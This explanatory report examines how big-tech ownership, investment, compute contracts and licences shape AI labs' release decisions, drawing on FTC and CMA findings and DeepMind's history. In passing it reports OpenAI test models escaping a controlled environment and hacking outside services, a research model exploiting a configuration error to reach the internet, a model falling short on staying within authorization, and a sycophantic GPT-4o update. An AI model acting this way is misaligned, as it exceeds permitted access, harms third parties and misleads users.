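# How ownership by, or dependence on, a large technology company affects an AI developer's control over its releases

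## What does it take to control a release decision?

Most of the companies that build leading AI models either belong to a large technology company or depend on one. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta builds its models in-house. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are separate companies but rely on larger ones for investment, computing power and some of their access to customers. These ties matter for safety because a developer sometimes has good reason to withhold a model that the company behind it may have good reason to want released.

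A release decision is a decision about whether to train, deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, and on what terms. Training is included because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### Holding a model back

A developer may hold a model back because people could do serious harm with it, because it acts in ways the developer cannot yet control, or because it isn't very good.

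In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded in part by halting reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also gave a second reason for the pause, early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework. This safety framework is OpenAI's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and said its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running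 the models being monitored.

A developer can also delay a release by putting off the launch of a model it has already built. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI never released version 6.1, so customers waited nearly two months more for their next upgrade.

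On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was a restricted release to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

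Developers also withdraw models without being ordered to. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back a GPT-4o update three days after shipping it, because the update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

### The kinds of tie

Full ownership is the simplest case. The parent company holds all the shares, picks the managers and sets the budget, so the lab has only as much autonomy as the parent allows.

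The influence that comes with a minority stake is harder to judge, and the stake's size can be badly misleading, because owning part of a company doesn't always bring a say in it. Voting shares let their holders vote on general company matters, chiefly on who sits on the board. Non-voting shares carry a claim on profits but no such vote. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the stock market flotation planned for November 2026, all in non-voting shares. A single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

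The developer's legal form also affects release decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This form allows directors to accept a delay that costs shareholders money, but doesn't require them to.

The remaining ties are commercial contracts. A model licence lets a partner use a developer's models in its own products; Microsoft has one from OpenAI. A compute contract supplies the data-centre capacity a developer uses to train its models and run them for customers. Many of these are minimum-spend (or take-or-pay) contracts, under which the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft very large sums "regardless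 of actual usage".

The last kind is distribution. A developer that sells through a partner's cloud or products gains customers it might not find alone, but it shares control of the channel. When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic gave a date for its own services but promised access on the three big clouds only "as quickly as possible". The channel also affects how well a developer can restrict a model. Anthropic warned investors that its customer checks vary by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out. NDTV Profit reported the warning from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

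The table shows the main ties as of mid-November 2026. The figure for Microsoft's share of OpenAI is from Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* and dates from the October 2025 restructuring. Later funding may have changed the share.

| Developer | Full owner | Large minority investors | Computing power | Licence and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | None | Mainly the owner's | Google's cloud and products |
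| Meta's AI labs | Meta | None | Mainly the owner's | Mainly Meta's own products |
| xAI | SpaceX | None | Mainly the owner's | Mainly its own products |
| OpenAI | None | Microsoft (about 27%), among others | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and others | Own services; Microsoft licenses the models and sells them on its cloud |
| Anthropic | None | Amazon (14.7%) and Google (13.7%), both without votes, among others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and others | Own services; Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds |

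Smaller independent labs tend to resemble the last two rows more than the first three. They rent computing capacity and sell partly through the large cloud providers, and they usually have much less money in reserve.

### The four questions

How much any of these ties affects a release decision depends on whether the outside company can use it to order a release, forbid one, release the model itself, or make the developer worse off for waiting.

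Votes affect only the first two, and only indirectly. Shareholders do not normally vote on product launches. They elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive (or a committee under them) decides when a model ships. A shareholder with a majority of the votes can order or forbid a release in the sense that it can keep replacing directors until the company complies. A holder of non-voting shares can do neither unless a contract gives it a right of consent.

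The other two questions have little to do with votes. A partner with a copy of the model and a licence that covers it can put the model into its own product without a board seat. A developer also has to pay its suppliers, whoever owns its shares. According to NDTV Profit's report on Anthropic's prospectus, the company earns money mostly as customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default on its financing. Delaying a model can slow growth. The prospectus also warns that the big cloud companies sell competing models and could favour them on price, placement or access to computing power.

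A rich partner can also make it easier for a lab to delay a release. A lab inside Alphabet or Meta does not need sales of its newest model to cover next month's costs, and an investor that believes in a lab's caution can fund the delay. Dependence on a large company therefore doesn't by itself determine the answer to the fourth question.

Outside companies sometimes influence a release in ways that the four questions don't fully cover. In June, the government issued an order against Fable 5 after a report that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Their finding helped take the model off the market for more than two weeks, although Amazon was an investor without votes and only the government had the power to forbid the release. Anthropic's account gives no sign that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn, and Amazon was itself a sales channel for it.

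### An invented case

Suppose a lab called Alder has finished training a new model, and its safety team wants three more months to stop the model from taking actions that users haven't authorised. Northgate, a large software company, owns 20% of Alder in non-voting shares. It also has a licence to use Alder's models in its office software, and rents computing power to Alder under a contract with a minimum payment of $200 million a month.

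Northgate cannot order the launch. Its shares carry no votes, so it cannot remove the directors who agreed to the delay. But the licence may set a delivery date. A promise to hand over the next model by 1 March would come close to an order, because Northgate could claim damages if the developer missed the date.

Northgate also cannot forbid a launch unless one of the contracts gives it that power. That power would not help Northgate in this case, because Alder, not Northgate, wants to wait.

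Whether Alder's delay also holds back Northgate depends on one clause of the licence. If the licence covers every model from the day training ends, Northgate may put the new one into its office software in the first week of the delay, provided it has a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or some other access to the model. Alder would then have delayed only its own product, and the unauthorised actions would happen in Northgate's software. If the licence covers only models that Alder has already put on general sale, Northgate has to wait as well.

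Delaying a launch also costs Alder money. Suppose its existing models bring in $250 million a month, the new one would add $100 million, and Alder spends $200 million a month on computing power and $80 million on everything else. With the launch, Alder makes $70 million a month (350 − 200 − 80). Without it, Alder loses $30 million a month (250 − 200 − 80), so a three-month delay leaves it $300 million worse off than launching would have.

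If Alder paid only for the capacity it used, and serving the new model's customers took $60 million of the $200 million a month, Alder would save that $60 million each month it waited. The delay would then cost $120 million instead of $300 million. The minimum-spend contract accounts for the $180 million difference.

That figure needs careful reading because Alder owes the minimum payment whether or not it launches. The payment therefore isn't a cost of waiting, though without the contract Alder would have spent less while it waited. Alder could also use the idle machines, perhaps for the tests it wants to run in those three months. The amount of cash it has may matter more than either point. With $2 billion, Alder can cover a $90 million shortfall over three months without asking anyone's permission. With $50 million, it runs out during the second month and has to raise money, most obviously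 from Northgate, which wants the model in its office software.

### Pressure that leaves no record

Contracts and share registers show what a partner could do, but it is much harder to establish what the partner actually did. If Alder's chief executive guesses that Northgate would resent a delay, and so launches on time, no order is given or refused, and outsiders see only an ordinary launch. Pressure that fails is more likely to become known because the two sides will have argued about it. A short list of known clashes between labs and their backers is therefore weak evidence that the backers exert little pressure.

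Release standards leave plenty of room for commercial influence. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit. Commercial reasons can decide a close call, and the people who made it may not know afterwards that they did.

A delay that a company attributes to safety may also have other causes. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", which is a safety matter, and on how it told users what work it had done, which seems at least partly a matter of ordinary product quality. Bloomberg also reported that the eventual replacement was meant to be more efficient at difficult tasks, and that OpenAI was raising money at the time, having postponed its stock market flotation to the following year. Any of this might have affected the timing, and the public account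 doesn't establish whether safety was the whole reason or a minor one.

In a legal disclosure, OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. A spokesperson called this a standard disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years, Mint reported. OpenAI does depend on Microsoft, but the disclosure isn't evidence that Microsoft has ever threatened to change or end the partnership.

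OpenAI's training pauses are firmer evidence, because they delayed the company's own work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now blocks internet access while training its most advanced models. So a large outside shareholder and heavy reliance on other companies' computing power do not rule out a pause of a week or two. But both pauses were short and followed security breaches, the first of them very public, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI could hold back a finished model for three months without an incident to justify the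 delay. Nearly everything known about the pauses also comes from OpenAI. Documents not written for publication, such as internal messages disclosed in lawsuits, and the contracts themselves would be better evidence.

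## What rights do partnership contracts give the large companies?

AI developers and their large partners keep most of their contracts secret, but competition officials in the United States and Britain have seen some of them and published their findings. The officials were looking for harm to competition and discussed releases only briefly. They also redacted the most sensitive passages, sometimes including parts of key sentences.

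### What the US officials found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. One group of questions covered the partnerships' practical effects, including "decisions around new product releases".

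The FTC published the staff's findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The findings are based on documents supplied up to September 2024, and the companies have since renegotiated important terms. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a right without naming the partnership. They also said the report offers no formal legal or economic analysis. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the study's significance under the second Trump administration uncertain.

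In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold through its own API (the interface by which other companies' software uses a model). According to the FTC's staff, the developer therefore could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or draw customers to its own API by keeping substantially better models there. In an internal document, one cloud company said its "core ask" was to have models and updates at the same time. It had also sought equal treatment in features, prices, marketing and pay for sales staff.

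A parity clause allows a developer to withhold a model from everyone, but it could prevent a partial release. Suppose a lab wants to run a risky model only on its own service for a month, where it can watch how people use it, before offering it through another company's cloud. As the FTC describes the clause, the lab could not do that. If the cloud company's engineers needed six more weeks to get the model running, the lab would also have to wait for them.

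The clause may have exceptions for trials or safety problems, but the published text doesn't mention any. It also isn't clear who it bound. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, it gave a firm date only for its own services, which would be hard to reconcile with a strict parity clause. Either Anthropic never had such a clause, or the clause allowed exceptions, had been waived, or had lapsed by then.

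Rights to be consulted are weaker, because a developer can ignore advice. At least one partnership lets the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitles the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The FTC redacted the subject on which one partner could give input. Its staff thought these rights might allow some influence, but noted that partners had used them to varying extents. A partner that hears early about a planned delay can still argue against it before the decision is final.

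Board seats can serve a similar purpose. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until July 2024. Before that, one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

A partner's rights to a developer's technology determine whether the partner could release a model itself. The FTC's staff found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, sometimes with a right to test it or sell products based on it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". His claim doesn't settle whether Microsoft could launch a finished model that OpenAI had chosen to hold back, and the FTC's staff didn't address that question.

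The partners' financial rights give them a reason to want releases but no power to require them. By January 2025, according to public figures the FTC collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Press reports indicated that all three partnerships gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue, including revenue from the developer's own API, which means the partner loses money when a model is late.

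Much of the investment comes back to the cloud companies as fees, because the developers agreed to buy large amounts of computing power from them. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, since it could use the machines itself or resell the capacity if the partner ran out of money. The developer's obligation to pay matters more for releases than the cloud company's risk, because it can make delaying a release expensive.

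Many of the other rights in the contracts have little to do with releases. The partners design chips together, share training data and, in at least one case, lend each other engineers. One cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure. These arrangements make it hard to keep a finished model secret from the partner, but they don't give the partner any say in when the model comes out.

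### The British ladder of control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if the deal counts as a merger, so it had to ask how much control the large company had, a question the FTC's staff did not have to answer.

British law recognises three levels of control, which the CMA set out in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The highest is a controlling interest, meaning outright legal control. The next is de facto control, where one company can determine another's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, where one company can affect another's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, but can't determine it. "Policy" means the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The timing of a product launch would surely count, as would pricing and the choice of customers.

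A company can have material influence over another without owning any of its shares. Morrison Foerster, in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, explains that a commercial contract can be enough if it makes one side economically dependent on the other. In the invented case of Alder and Northgate, Northgate has no votes, but it could still have material influence, the lowest level of control, if Alder had nowhere else to rent computing power.

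The CMA has jurisdiction over a deal that gives one company material influence over another only if the target has a large enough UK turnover (more than £70 million at the time of the Amazon case) or the two companies together account for at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service. A four-month time limit also applies.

| Partnership | Decision | Finding on control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
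| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 2024 | The staff Microsoft hired counted as a business | Merger cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High degree of material influence, but not de facto control | No new merger |

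The CMA opened the OpenAI case in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA asked whether that influence had become de facto control. It decided that it had not.

Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and its voting rights covered little beyond the usual investor protections. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had more influence through its supply of computing power, for which it had been OpenAI's exclusive provider, and through its exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. Both companies could sell products based on that technology, subject to restrictions.

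OpenAI acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, but it kept the right of first refusal on new computing capacity and remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API. The CMA gave these changes particular weight when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

The case also produced the clearest public sign that a large company could block a developer's plans. The contract contained consent provisions, which both companies described to the CMA, but the CMA redacted their description. The next sentence begins with "However" and refers to "numerous instances" in the companies' internal documents, but what they were instances of is also redacted. One unredacted example is a planned collaboration between OpenAI and a maker of software that competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI raised it with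 Microsoft, and it did not go ahead. This suggests that Microsoft had some say over whom OpenAI did business with, but it is weaker evidence that Microsoft had a say over when a model was safe to launch.

In another passage, the CMA began a sentence with "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models" and blacked out the rest. So the contract restricted what both companies could do with the models, but outsiders don't know how.

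Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on "significant business issues", according to the CMA's decision in *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA blacked out the examples of those issues, so the public can't tell whether a delay to an important model would be one. It said that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the two companies' combined market share was too small, so reports that it "cleared" the investment are easy to misread.

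According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had the right to be told first about a possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This right could greatly affect who owns Anthropic, but it has no direct effect on a release.

When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Google's investment in Anthropic, it looked at Google's possible influence as a shareholder and through consultation rights, according to Verdict. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that Google had not gained the ability to materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, Computer Weekly reported. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA relied in particular on the fact that Google's contracts were not exclusive, so Anthropic could rent computing power and sell its models elsewhere.

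The CMA had used the same approach for Mistral, a French developer. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) describes a deal that combined an investment, a multiyear supply of computing power and a commitment to offer Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud. The investment was only €15 million, according to Fortune (2024).

The Inflection deal was different because Microsoft hired some of the company's staff and acquired some of its assets. The CMA treated the hired team as a business that Microsoft could acquire, so it was able to review the deal even though Microsoft hadn't bought the company.

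European officials also considered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that they saw no need for a formal investigation, because the partnership fell short of a takeover.

The large company may still influence releases after any of these outcomes. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence at OpenAI but still had no merger to review. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it warned that its decision did not rule out competition concerns. Bamford gave a similar warning, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

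A contract can also affect a lab's releases without giving anyone material influence over the lab. For example, a parity clause might stop a lab from testing a model on its own service first, even if the lab could still decide its strategy, its prices and almost everything else. Conversely, a partner with a high degree of material influence could use it only to keep the lab from working with competitors.

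### Does depending on a cloud amount to being owned?

Critics of the large technology companies argue that these legal distinctions matter little, because a lab can't risk displeasing them, whoever holds the voting rights. Few companies can supply the computing power that leading models need, and the same companies fund the labs and sell their models to customers. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that, after the decision, Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove accused the government of letting Big Tech "gobble up the current generation of cutting-edge tech". Microsoft replied that the partnership promoted competition and innovation.

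The FTC's findings partly support the critics. Its staff wrote that the cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing power for the developers they studied, and that it was unclear whether a developer could get either without accepting the partner's other terms. Switching suppliers can be difficult even when the contract allows it, because software written for one maker's chips may not run on another's.

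Amazon consistently told the CMA that it had no material influence over Anthropic. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, supported Amazon's position, arguing that Amazon was taking only a minority stake, Anthropic would remain a separate company and the deal was not exclusive. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it.

In September 2024 OpenAI changed its account. It gave the CMA a new description of Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used its potential leverage. The details are blacked out, but OpenAI was no longer claiming to be free of influence. By then it wanted to restructure itself, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stress Microsoft's power, which it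 had had a reason to play down in 2023.

I would put more weight on the companies' internal documents than on Microsoft's admission that it had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft risked little by making that admission, because it had acquired the influence in 2019 and the CMA was out of time to review it. The companies did not write the internal documents for the regulator, and those documents led the CMA to conclude that Microsoft used its influence to bring OpenAI's plans into line with its own commercial aims.

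It is too strong to say that Microsoft owned OpenAI in 2025, because OpenAI raised money elsewhere, made deals that did not suit Microsoft and chose its own research. But OpenAI's early claim of full independence was wrong. There is less evidence about Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic and reached no view on whether Amazon did. Both decisions date from 2024, before much of the growth in Anthropic's business and computing contracts.

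The companies' stronger argument is that developers now use several suppliers. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each getting computing power from at least four companies. A supplier that threatened to cut off one of these labs over a release would risk losing a very large customer to its competitors.

Having several suppliers still leaves some problems. If more than one cloud company has a parity clause, a lab may have to get its model ready on all of their clouds before it can launch on its own service. The minimum payments also add up. If Alder split its computing between Northgate and a competitor and promised each $100 million a month, Northgate would have much less hold over Alder, but Alder would owe $200 million even in a month when it launched nothing.

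## What became of DeepMind's plans for independence from Google?

Large technology companies gained influence over OpenAI and Anthropic through contracts and minority stakes. Google needs neither to influence DeepMind, which it has owned outright since 2014. DeepMind's founders tried to use a contract to protect the lab from Google, then spent years asking, without success, for a legal structure that Google couldn't simply override.

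### The terms of the sale

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a small research company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at almost any mental task. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. He wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control, and the two sides agreed that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity.

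They also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale, according to 9to5Google's summary of the same article, which relied on a person familiar with the deal. The contract reportedly barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Hassabis and his original team controlled that board, according to Futurism's summary of the article.

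If that account is right, the founders had won considerable control over releases. Under those terms, Google could not have taken DeepMind's unfinished or withheld models for its own products, and the ethics board could have refused to release an AGI that Google wanted to sell.

But the board's reported power covered only AGI. Google could have ordered the release of any lesser system without breaking that promise, and every model sold so far is arguably a lesser system. If Google decides which models count as AGI, it can also avoid the board by not classifying its best model as AGI.

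Neither company has published the agreement, and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. So outsiders can't check how the contract defined AGI, whether it had an end date or whether it is still in force. These details still matter because Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that AGI was "close at hand".

It also isn't known who could have enforced the agreement, which may matter more than its wording. Suppose Northgate, the software company in the invented case, buys all of Alder and promises in a contract that Alder's safety committee can block any launch. If the committee blocks a model and Northgate launches it anyway, Alder could sue for breach of contract. But Northgate now chooses Alder's directors, so it can replace any who want to sue with others who will agree to rewrite the contract. The promise is safe only if someone Northgate can't dismiss has the right to enforce it,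 such as an independent trust with a special share in Alder, or the founders in their own names.

### Seven years of proposals

DeepMind's safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. The meeting did not lead to a working system of outside oversight. By December Musk had helped found OpenAI, which gave him a conflict of interest. Outside overseers need to know what a lab is building before the public does, but a lab is unlikely to tell someone who is about to compete with it. Other people who know enough to judge a new AI system often have their own interests in the industry too.

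DeepMind's leaders also sought a separate legal structure. One plan was for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both companies. If DeepMind's members had wanted to delay a model and Alphabet's had wanted to launch it, each side would have needed two of the three outsiders for a majority.

That would have been a large change from full ownership, but its effect would have depended on the details. Alphabet might have kept the right to choose the outside members or to abolish the board. The board might also have decided only the largest questions, such as a sale of the company or the arrival of AGI, and left ordinary launches to managers.

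DeepMind also depended on Google for money. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google was covering the lab's large losses. Even a lab that controls its own board can give way if its owner threatens to cut its budget. DeepMind's leaders considered raising money from outside Google, which would have weakened such a threat. But new investors would have wanted something in return, and the lab would still have needed someone to supply a great deal of computing power.

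In 2018 Alphabet's board received the proposals in a paper. The directors had reason to be wary, since a truly independent DeepMind could have taken more of Alphabet's money and then refused to let Google use the results.

In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders' ideas had included a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

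Hassabis also said on the call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This may not have been the ethics board of 2014, but if both reports are accurate, the power to review DeepMind's most important work had passed from its founders to its owner. Such a board could still stop a dangerous launch, but it is much less likely to stop one that Google's chief executive badly wants.

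In response to the Journal's report, DeepMind said it had kept its operational autonomy. This is consistent with the report, because a subsidiary can choose its own research projects, hire its own staff and run its own offices for years while its parent keeps the legal power to overrule it. That power had less effect on releases in 2021 than it would today, because DeepMind was mainly a research lab and Google had few reasons to hurry its models to market.

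Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. The 1843 article relied on a person familiar with the sale for its account of the contract, and the Journal relied on people familiar with the founders' plans. *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis and DeepMind, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis is the best-placed witness, but he also has a stake in how the story is told. Founders who sold their company may well remember the protections they negotiated as stronger than they were. The basic outcome is less open to doubt, since DeepMind is still wholly owned by Alphabet.

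### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave Google a strong commercial reason to want DeepMind's help. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the stated purpose was to "significantly accelerate" progress, and they described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race.

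The 2023 merger with Google Brain ended what remained of DeepMind's plan for independence, but it also put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Before the merger, he could perhaps have delayed a DeepMind model, but Google could have released a similar one built by Google Brain. Afterwards, DeepMind's leaders also ran the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Google went further in this direction a year later, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was transferring the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In June 2025 it made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, its first chief AI architect, responsible for AI-powered product development across Google. He would report directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Google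 names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

That appointment could be evidence for or against DeepMind's independence. It gave one of the lab's most senior people a say in how Google used AI across the company. But it also gave that person direct access to Pichai and a job that Google would presumably judge by its products.

### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

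Hassabis described his new role in a memo published in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. He could still be very influential as an adviser, given his Nobel prize and long history with the people he advises. But if he thought a Gemini model needed three more months of safety work, he would now have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to wait.

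He also wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". So the new titles may partly have recorded an earlier change, and Hassabis probably lost day-to-day control before August.

The memos in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) are mostly about speed. Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. Memos like these are meant to reassure staff and investors, so they shouldn't be read as statements of release policy. They do show that Google expected the new leadership to move faster, at a time when its next large model was months late.

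The Financial Times described a broader shift of control from DeepMind's London headquarters to Silicon Valley, according to Insider.gr's *Google*. Kavukcuoglu had moved to California the year before and worked there with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, whose influence was growing. The aim was to turn a culture of scientific research into a business built on AI products.

Some of this may reflect a disagreement about research as much as about control. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription company, arguing that Google needed to catch up in coding. He said Hassabis cared more about research such as world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves), even where it mattered less to competition. Shipper was an outsider and did not claim that the two sides had clashed over safety.

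Later that month Google announced that it would move DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, which handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) attributes the news to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who reviewed the internal email. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

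Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. The second worry is more practical, because a tester who learns about a dangerous ability early can ask the developers to fix it while that is still fairly easy. In the week before launch, the only remedy may be a delay, which everyone else has reason to resist.

*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Google's Helen King said the team would keep its access and computing power and would go on publishing outside the company. A reasonable argument for the move is that people who test a model shouldn't answer to the people who want to launch it, and after August the head of DeepMind was a man whose main task was to deliver Gemini on schedule.

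Moving to global affairs is an odd way to gain independence, however, because staff there defend Google to governments, and a test that finds a serious risk in a Google model makes that job harder. The move is also hard to reconcile with Google's reasoning in 2024, when it wanted its Responsible AI teams closer to the people building the models. Different staff may be involved, but that reasoning applies at least as well to a team that tests whether Gemini can help with biological weapons.

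### Did the promises lapse, or did the lab gain influence?

The less flattering interpretation is that Google kept its promises of autonomy to DeepMind while doing so required little sacrifice, and stopped once DeepMind's technology became central to its business. The order of events fits this. The founders got their most generous terms when DeepMind was a small research company and lost the argument about legal structure in 2021. Google then merged DeepMind with Google Brain within months of ChatGPT's success. As far as outsiders know, no one ever had both the right and the will to hold Google to the 2014 agreement.

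A former employee's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a similar weakness in another commitment. The author wanted DeepMind to keep its existing position against supporting autonomous weapons while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for deals without restrictions on such use. Over several months, the author asked many people, including senior ones, to act, and nearly all declined. The essay is a campaigner's account of an effort that went badly, and the people who declined may have had better reasons than it suggests. Still, the author had to rely on colleagues' help and could not enforce the commitment like a contract.

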